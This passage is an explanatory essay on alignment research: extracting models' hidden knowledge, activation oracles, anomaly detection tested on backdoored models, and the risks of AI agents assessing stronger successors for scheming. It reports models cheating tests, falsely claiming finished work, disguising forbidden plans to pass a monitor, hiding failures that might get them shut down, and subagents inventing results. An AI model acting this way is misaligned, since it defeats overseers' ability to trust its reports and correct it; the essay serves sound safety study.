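Developers could also train a model on poor labels and hope that it does better than its teacher. Later in 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea, called weak-to-strong generalization. They had small models label questions, then trained much larger models on those labels, including the wrong ones. The larger models often became more accurate than the small ones. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that the larger models avoided some of the small models' errors but not all, and expect simple, systematic errors to survive. This fits the theorem about learnable mistakes. Human errors may be especially easy for a model to learn because it has read so much human writing.

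Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without a teacher. Jiaxin Wen also led the disputed study of how training affects hurried reviewers. The new method, internal coherence maximization, has a model label its own training examples as follows:

1. It gives random labels to about eight examples.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the labels so far.
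3. If two labels contradict each other, for instance by marking two different answers to one sum as true, it looks for the best consistent combination.
4. It keeps the new label if the overall score rises. Early in the search, it often keeps a label that lowers the score too, to avoid getting stuck.

The score is α*P* − *I*. *P* is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the others, *I* is the number of contradictions, and α weights *P* against *I*. If the labels follow one idea, such as mathematical correctness, the model can predict each label from the rest. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels very predictable, but the penalty for contradictions helps rule that out.

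Wen and colleagues then trained models on these labels and compared them with models trained on external labels. The figures are the percentages of test questions that the models judged correctly.

| Task | Labels from outside | Model's own labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
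| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | not tested |

In the third row, the outside labels came from one crowd worker per example, and the answer key was a majority vote of four people. The model's own labels did better, which shows that the method can reproduce a human consensus more accurately than individual workers do. The result can't show whether the method would find the right answer where the consensus is wrong.

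The blog posts are a better test of knowledge that an evaluator lacks. Five annotators identified the bloggers' gender correctly only 60 percent of the time, and the method recovered about 96 percent of the gap between their accuracy and that of a model trained on correct labels. The experimenters could score the method because the bloggers had reported their own gender, so the answer key didn't depend on anyone's ability to judge the text. But gender is a familiar idea that runs through human writing, unlike the relation between the weak constants.

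The method fails when the model has no reason to think of the right idea. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked a model to label the better poem in each pair without telling it about this preference. Its labels matched the reader's preferences no better than guesses would.

They also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward based on the model's own labels. On average it scored as well as a version trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and code. Another Claude reward model did the scoring so, as with Leike's alignment measure, a fault that the scoring model doesn't detect has no effect on the score.

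*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods that look for coherent labels succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that generated the data. In that case, human writing has already supplied some of the supervision. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that a much simpler procedure, using about 2,000 training examples, closed 91 to 99 percent of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. With about 30,000 examples, correct labels improved the model more than its own labels did, probably because so many examples teach it something new. They see no strong reason to expect such techniques to extract superhuman knowledge, since a widely held false belief can also be consistent and prominent.

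### When something is more prominent than the truth

Canavan and colleagues tested how easily prominent features mislead these methods. They used pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one solution in each pair at random. When the mark was a sentence in which a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On comments from a fact-checking website, nearly every method sorted statements by political leaning, even with a prompt about whether the statements were true.

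Another experiment is closer to the payments firm's problem. The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, but nearly all the training examples were safe, as they would be in practice. The score was the chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, every method trained on them scored 0.75 or less. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

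The probe's success gives some reason to hope that honesty on easy questions will carry over to hard ones. But political leaning misled the same probe, along with other methods, so carry-over on one task is weak evidence that it will happen on another.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with political value judgments, which have no objective answer. The methods were about as confident about the politics as about the maths, when they should have been confident only about the maths. Combining several probes, or mixing labelled and unlabelled training, only partly helped.

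These experiments show that high scores on standard benchmarks can make such methods look more reliable than they are. They are not a failed replication of the work by Wen and colleagues, because they used a way of generating labels that takes less compute, did not train models on the results, and included some artificial datasets. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where nobody has the answers, a method may fail unnoticed until the consequences are catastrophic.

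### Asking another model about the activations

A probe answers one question, and someone has to think of that question before training the probe. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and any question in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one by training a copy of the model they want to study on about a million examples. These include questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage.

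Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models by Cywiński and colleagues. One group of these models hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models that secretly follow encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method of that kind. On two of the three types of secret, the oracles matched or beat the best methods that only converse with the model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and that they give an answer even when they have little evidence for it.

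Later tests were less encouraging. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested the published oracles for Qwen3 models and found about half of their answers vague or generic. Even a correct answer may come from *text inversion*, where the oracle reconstructs the nearby words from the activations and answers from those. To rule this out, the testers wrote maths problems in pairs, one complete and one missing a necessary quantity, and found neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the model's work on both. The words in these phrases were therefore the same whether or not the quantity was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both problems in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing quantity, and it reported missing information for 59 percent of the complete problems.

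In another test, the researchers altered a model's activations slightly to make it talk more like a pirate. The oracle detected the change even when it was too weak for a language model reading only the text to detect. So oracles use information beyond the nearby words, at least when the change affects the model's general style.

An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations. When the testers asked what a Qwen3 model was concealing about censored topics, the oracle sometimes revealed more when given no activations, since it came from the same model and its training had loosened the censorship. A correct answer in a test therefore may not show that the oracle read the activations. The source of an answer wouldn't matter to the payments firm if the answer contained a relation that an engineer could confirm. But if the oracle reported no weakness, the firm couldn't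 tell whether the oracle had read the activations correctly or hadn't read them at all.

The standard recipe also assumes that developers have a clean copy of the model from before it acquired the unwanted trait. If an agent picked up the relation between the constants during its original training, there may be no clean copy. In an experiment described on LessWrong, researchers started from models that already had an unusual trait, and the resulting oracles rarely detected it. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that confidently fail to report a concept even though a simple probe can still find it inside them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better training conversations and using activations from several layers. These changes made the oracles easier to use, but the accompanying post, *Building better activation oracles*, calls the gains in capability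 "marginal".

### Descriptions without an answer key

Developers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction by using two models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both score better when the reconstruction is closer to the original. After an initial stage that teaches the models to work with summaries of texts, the reconstructions account for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations. Further training raises this to 60 to 80 percent.

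A description can score well without being true or even readable. In practice the descriptions are readable, but they contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the text never mentions. Some descriptions have still helped researchers find faults. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language, a fault they could confirm once they knew where to look.

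They also used the method to find out whether a model believes it is being tested when it doesn't say so. Nobody can check that belief directly, so they looked at whether the results changed as expected. Descriptions mentioned testing more often for conversations from tests than for those from ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made a test more realistic. This is a reasonable way to gain confidence in a method when the right answers are unknown, but it requires some idea of when the belief should be stronger. The firm could compare the agent's activations for published generators that cryptographers consider sound with those for generators they consider weak, but it wouldn't know what to expect for a generator whose weakness no one has discovered.

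### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

Harris and colleagues change what a model learns from bad feedback instead of reading its activations. They add a description of the evaluator to every training example, such as how biased or easily persuaded it is. When they use the trained model, they describe a better evaluator than any in training and hope that the model will produce what such an evaluator would approve.

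In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a small model on political articles labelled by their progressive or conservative slant, then asked it for "UNBIASED" writing. A judge model rated 64.8 percent of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent when the training articles had no labels and 49.4 percent when the labels were randomly assigned. Before this training, the model had scored 82.0 percent, so the labels limited the damage from the biased data but did not improve the original model. The judge was also closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as a sign only of the effect's direction, not its size.

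In the other experiment, a user gave an answer to a simple addition problem and the model had to judge it. The reward depended on a number *s*, which measured how much the evaluator liked to see the model agree:

| | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "correct" | the larger of 1 and *s* | *s* |
| Model says "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values are evenly spread, a model that isn't given *s* earns an average of 1 for accepting a wrong answer, the same as for rejecting it, so it gains nothing by checking the sum. A model that is given *s* should reject wrong answers whenever *s* is below 1. Harris and colleagues then gave the model an *s* of 0, below any value used in training. Its accuracy averaged 73.8 percent, compared with 51.5 percent without labels. The method worked in six of nine training runs and failed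 in the other three.

This was a fairly short extrapolation, because every value of *s* between 0.5 and 1 already rewarded the model for rejecting wrong answers. For the weak constants, every evaluator in training would approve the generator. The firm could describe an evaluator who knows everything the agent knows, but the agent would have to work out for itself what that evaluator would say.

A more ambitious proposal would distinguish claims from facts throughout the training data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose recording most texts as "someone claimed X" and reserving the plain statement "X" for measurements, proofs and hypotheses about the world. A model trained to explain these records could then estimate the probability that X is true, rather than the probability that people say it. They support this with a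 formal argument that depends on several assumptions. They specify what the marking step must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

### Looking good for an unusual reason

After its 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center looked for an approach that wouldn't depend on finding truth inside the model. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Researchers would explain how the model's internal computation produces that appearance, then check whether the same explanation accounts for the picture in each new case.

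Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two frames of the video. The picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation, that the same object stayed in place, no longer applies. A detector that looks for unusual processing could flag this case without being designed to recognize theft. It might also flag an input that looks ordinary and pass one that looks strange.

ARC suggested testing such detectors on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The experimenter would give the detector an input containing the trigger, and the detector would have to flag that the model produced its output in an unusual way. The test is easy to score because the experimenter planted the trigger.

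A flag would mean only that the reason is new. If the payments firm had trusted examples from two families of sound generators, a sound generator from a third family might also trigger a flag. The firm would also need to be sure that its trusted examples were sound, because if some contained the weak constants, the weakness would be part of the normal explanation.

The approach needs a precise definition of "explanation", and ARC hasn't found a good enough one. In a later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". This is his own view, not necessarily ARC's.

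ARC now concentrates on using a model's weights to estimate how often it will fail, before seeing it fail. Its rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The overview illustrates this with the numbers below 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. Ordinary sampling would estimate that, across all the numbers, the even share exceeds the odd share by 40/1,000, or 4 percentage points. ARC instead starts by assuming that the two are equally common and that each number's result is unrelated to the others. The 1,000 results then correct the estimate only for the numbers checked, so the estimated difference is 40 divided by 1.07 billion, which is practically zero.

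Such an estimate can be badly wrong if its starting assumptions are wrong. ARC hopes that every such error has a structural cause that researchers can find and add to the estimate. For simple networks with random weights, its methods already beat sampling on average. Training puts structure into a network's weights, and ARC hopes to record that structure as it forms. ARC acknowledges in its overview that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

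If the programme succeeded, developers could train against failures too rare to show up in any test. They would still need a mathematical definition of failure, which the overview calls the most neglected part of the agenda. The firm could use an estimator to predict how often the agent will produce a certain kind of generator, but someone would first have to define an unsound generator in a way that doesn't depend on what reviewers believe.

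### What each method assumes about the cases nobody can check

All the methods extrapolate, but they rely on different assumptions about cases where no one has the answer.

| Method | What has to hold in those cases |
|---|---|
| Probes trained on known answers | What separates true from false in known cases also does so in unknown ones |
| CCS and coherent labels | No other consistent pattern is more prominent in the model than the truth |
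| Weak-to-strong generalization | The teacher's mistakes are harder to learn than the truth |
| Activation oracles | Practice on questions with known answers teaches the oracle to report what nobody else knows |
| Natural language autoencoders | A description good enough to rebuild an activation also states the relevant knowledge correctly |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | The model can work out what a better evaluator than any in training would approve |
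| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Bad work that looks good comes about differently from good work |

The assumption behind coherent labels looks especially doubtful for the weak constants, because everyone who reviews the generator would think it sound, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing probably represents that opinion prominently. A probe trained on published examples of weak generators has a better chance, but it may learn features of those designs and miss a weak generator with a new design. Anomaly detection doesn't depend on what reviewers think of the generator, provided that the trusted examples are sound, but nobody has a working version.

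The firm could run several methods together and investigate whenever they disagree. Agreement would be less informative, because a prominent human belief could cause the same error in both a probe and a set of coherent labels. The firm could also record the methods' answers about many generators and score them against attacks that mathematicians discover in later years. This would test the methods only on weaknesses that people eventually find, and the results might come too late for the generator the firm is using now.

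## Applying the distinction to safety research written by AI

AI agents are starting to do much of the research on methods like these. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that they already write almost all the code for alignment research at Anthropic. Suppose a company trusts its current model and has just trained a stronger successor. Many copies of the current model run experiments on the successor and write papers about it. The company then has to decide whether their findings justify releasing the successor.

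*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which a company uses an "overall safety assessment" to decide whether to release a successor model. The assessment estimates the probability that the successor isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the company releases the successor, which then helps to assess the next model. The paper assumes that the first model in the chain isn't scheming, and argues that the plan could still produce a convincing assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

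### Four parts of an assessment

In a hypothetical study, an agent tests whether the successor admits its mistakes. The agent writes a program that gives the successor 5,000 tasks, each with a step bound to fail, and asks for a report on each task. The successor admits the failure in 99 percent of the reports. The agent concludes that the successor is honest about its work, and the company combines this conclusion with other studies to estimate the risk of scheming.

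An error can enter at any of these stages. The questions used earlier to sort the payments firm's faults also work here:

| Part | Possible error | What a check would need |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program discards tasks that time out, and the successor often stalls instead of admitting a failure | An engineer's time, or a rerun that counts every task |
| Experiment | A file name reveals to the successor that this is a test | Somebody who thinks of file names, then a rerun with a neutral name |
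| Interpretation | The successor admits small failures but would hide one that might get it shut down | Knowledge of how it would behave in situations too dangerous to create |
| Combined estimate | Several studies depend on the same false assumption | Knowledge of what the studies share and how likely it is to be wrong |

Nobody has observed the error in the code yet, but an affordable check could find it. The same is true of the error in the experiment if the company can afford a reviewer or an AI critic that thinks of it. The file name example comes from Bowkis and colleagues, who imagine an agent calling its program "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. They add that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model may recognise a test from details that no human reviewer would examine.

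The interpretation is harder to check because the company can't safely put the successor in a position to do serious harm to see what it does. If the successor has information about how it would behave in that position, the company faces the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. But perhaps neither the successor nor the research agent has this information, in which case honest answers from both would not reveal an error in the interpretation.

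### Judgments that people get wrong

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp research tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't write down a rule for recognising one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as deciding what a test of today's model implies about a stronger one. At first, people would make most of the important judgments on these tasks. As automation progressed, agents would make more of them and eventually assemble the assessment too.

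Scientists have often made such judgments badly. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists were able to correct the error because they could keep testing their ideas. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have corrected their errors less reliably.

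One objection is that alignment research lacks a safe way to learn from a wrong verdict, because a company may release a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake. This objection is about the stakes, so how strong it is depends on what the released model can do. Companies have released flawed models and repaired them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Developers might not have time to repair a model that could take control of its own training or escape their systems.

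Human research has undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those in agents' research may be harder to find:

- Training on human approval favours errors that reviewers miss, as with the payments firm's patches.
- Agents make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers don't know to look for.
- Agents can produce far more research than people have time to read.
- Agents that share weights and training data tend to share errors.
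- Solutions for very capable systems may rest on arguments or concepts that people can't follow.

The second and third reasons mostly concern failures nobody has observed yet, since a reviewer can learn what mistakes agents tend to make and a company can pay for more reading. The fifth clearly concerns failures that no affordable check would reveal. The first and fourth can produce either kind.

Bowkis and colleagues say many errors in current models' work are relatively easy to catch. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. Testers could count these failures because they knew no honest solution existed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) likewise reports that models oversell their work and claim to have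 finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Failures of this kind have either been observed already or could be observed with an affordable check. The prediction that later errors will be harder to catch is an extrapolation from these failures.

At present, people usually choose the measures of alignment that agents try to improve. If agents start to design those measures, a flaw that reviewers miss in one of them will affect every study that uses it.

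### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the successor isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Treating the papers as independent would make the company far too confident.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the company initially puts the chance of scheming at 10 percent, and each paper reports one test. A model that isn't scheming passes every test, while a schemer passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. If the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 9,200 by Bayes' rule.

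Now let *a* be the chance that the shared theory is wrong, and suppose that if it is wrong, a schemer passes every test. The chance that a schemer passes *n* tests is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)/2ⁿ

If *a* is 0.2, the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 2.2 percent, roughly 200 times the first estimate. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would still leave it at about 2.2 percent.

A reviewer who notices the shared theory can correct much of this error, even if the value of *a* is a rough guess. Other connections are harder to find. Three results can look unrelated when a reviewer compares any two of them, even though two together determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If the successor learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that assumed it couldn't will fail together.

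The company could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers to leave fewer connections to consider, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing forms of debate solve the problem, because those forms mostly break a claim into a chain of deductions. In this case, each part yields a probability instead, and somebody has to work out how those probabilities depend on one another.

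### A researcher whose work people can read

Leike agrees that people don't know how to supervise models whose actions they can't understand, but he thinks they won't need to at first. His plan is to build a model that is only as good as people at alignment research, and aligned enough that they trust it to do this research more than they trust themselves. People could understand its work because it would be in their own field. He argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model at their level can too.

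The plan also relies on making progress measurable. Researchers can score several methods for supervising strong models by the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the gap between weak supervision and correct labels that a method closes. They can use automated audits to measure the alignment of released models, and test security measures by having models attack them. For other topics, Leike suggests writing a scoring guide, letting agents optimise for it, and revising it until it is hard to exploit.

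Leike says his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. The team's best guess is that the tasks for which it had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to improve. If agents lack good research judgment, Leike would train them on examples of it, or let them try many ideas and keep the best. He would also have them replicate the most interesting results many times. He adds that judgments of this kind take up only a small fraction of his team's research time.

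Replication is good at catching errors caused by bad luck or careless work, but much worse at catching errors caused by an assumption that every replicating agent shares. A critical reply to Leike's post makes this point, arguing that human science is trustworthy largely because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. It also disputes that fuzzy judgments are a small, separate part of research. An agent that writes an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and it isn't practical for reviewers to recheck every such decision.

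Researchers need correct labels to calculate the performance gap recovered. A company can use this measure to choose among methods, but it still has to judge whether the best one will work where there are no labels.

### Judging the work and judging how it came about

Being able to read a paper isn't always enough to judge it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can check its derivations or find out who wrote it and how they worked, and most people do some of both.

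Leike argues that people can judge research at their own level. Carlsmith agrees that if people could solve alignment alone, they must be able to recognise good human research. But reviewers usually have evidence that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer and not just to please them. When they have less such evidence about an AI agent, they have to examine its paper more thoroughly. Researchers also still disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

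Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields, they only have to see whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, they also have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think and argue. He considers humanity's record fairly strong in normal science and pretty weak in conceptual research.

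Studying whether the successor admits its mistakes begins with measuring a number and soon becomes normal science. Researchers can test one interpretation by giving the successor a more serious failure to report. Carlsmith acknowledges that combining all the evidence into an estimate of risk is at least partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy human-level researcher will mostly take experiments that people already know how to judge. Agents could then run a great many experiments to improve the methods for judging everything else.

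He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want agents to do biology or design products need to evaluate fuzzy work too. But he warns that solutions from other fields may arrive too late, after AI has accelerated its own development.

### What research agents did in 2026

Two projects from the summer of 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.8 very different research tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose problems with numerical scores. For each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and invented claims, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. Each attempt's score was based on three to five benchmarks and fell to zero if any of them failed to improve.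 The agents never saw the test questions.

The best-scoring method for each failure also improved results on another benchmark that Chen and colleagues had kept hidden from the agents. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is useful evidence that improvements can carry over to tests a method wasn't optimised for, although optimising for a single benchmark did not produce results that generalised.

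The agents' methods also did better than proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals closed 20 percent. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised its score somewhat.

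In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Leike's plan also depends on an older model helping to align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit used to measure its success, so the score is weaker evidence about anything the audit doesn't cover.

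A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. The monitor, also Opus 4.8, could read the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

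Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because they could test fixes with benchmarks instead of relying on people's impressions. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason why this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate, and say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves agents with nothing to optimise for.

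In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions without a score. The questions came from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect when data has changed too much for a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

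Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. But they tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

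That mistake would be especially dangerous in a safety assessment, which also requires deciding how much a null result proves. An agent that ran six tests for scheming and found nothing could make the same mistake. Here an expert could easily see the error, so it is at worst an example of a failure nobody had observed yet. It doesn't show that agents can get a false conclusion past specialists.

AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to cheat. Subagents (helper copies that did parts of the work) invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agents caught it each time.

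The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Members of the core team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which may have influenced the design. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the problems. Together, the two studies suggest that people can already hand AI a good deal of work that can be scored reliably, while interpretation still needs experts. They don't show whether experts would notice a much better agent's errors.

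### Choices for the parts nobody can check

Suppose the company has checked the code, repeated the experiments and brought in experts, but still can't tell whether the theory behind its ten papers is right. It could refuse to release the successor. If it wants to go further, it has several options, each with drawbacks.

The assessment could narrow its claim to state only that the successor passed ten tests, and that a schemer would have been very unlikely to pass them all if the theory is correct. Reviewers can check that statement. But the company still has to decide whether to release the successor, so somebody will have to guess how likely the theory is to be wrong, perhaps without writing the guess down. The claim can also become too narrow to be useful, as happened with the agents whose papers filled up with caveats.

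The company can also require the agents to present their work in a form that people can check. For example, the agents might have to use the theory to predict the successor's behaviour in new tests before anyone runs them. As a similar safeguard, Chen and colleagues made agents describe each method before seeing its result. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would leave people much less to read. The studies would score well if another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. However, agents may neglect important questions that don't fit the required form. A theory can also predict every test correctly and still fail in the dangerous situation that nobody can test.

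Limiting the stakes, for instance by giving the successor few permissions, makes a wrong estimate less harmful. But it gives up part of the benefit of a stronger model, and competitors may not accept the same limits. It also offers less protection if the successor does safety research, because a successor with access only to its own papers could still pass an error of judgment into the assessment of the next model.

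Finally, the company can rely on evidence about the process, such as how often the agents reach sound conclusions on questions that somebody knows the answer to. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on finished research that is too recent to be in their training data, and on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Reviewers need testing too. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a short post about a research proposal, suggests giving safety researchers faulty work without warning to see whether they notice the flaws. Its author thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that a similar one might.

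Good evidence about the process takes a lot of expert time, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Even with that evidence, the company has to judge how far success on known questions carries over to unknown ones, which is another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. A scheming agent could do well on the known questions to gain trust. Because the successor may make different mistakes from the current model, the company would also have to collect much of the evidence again before letting the successor take over the research.
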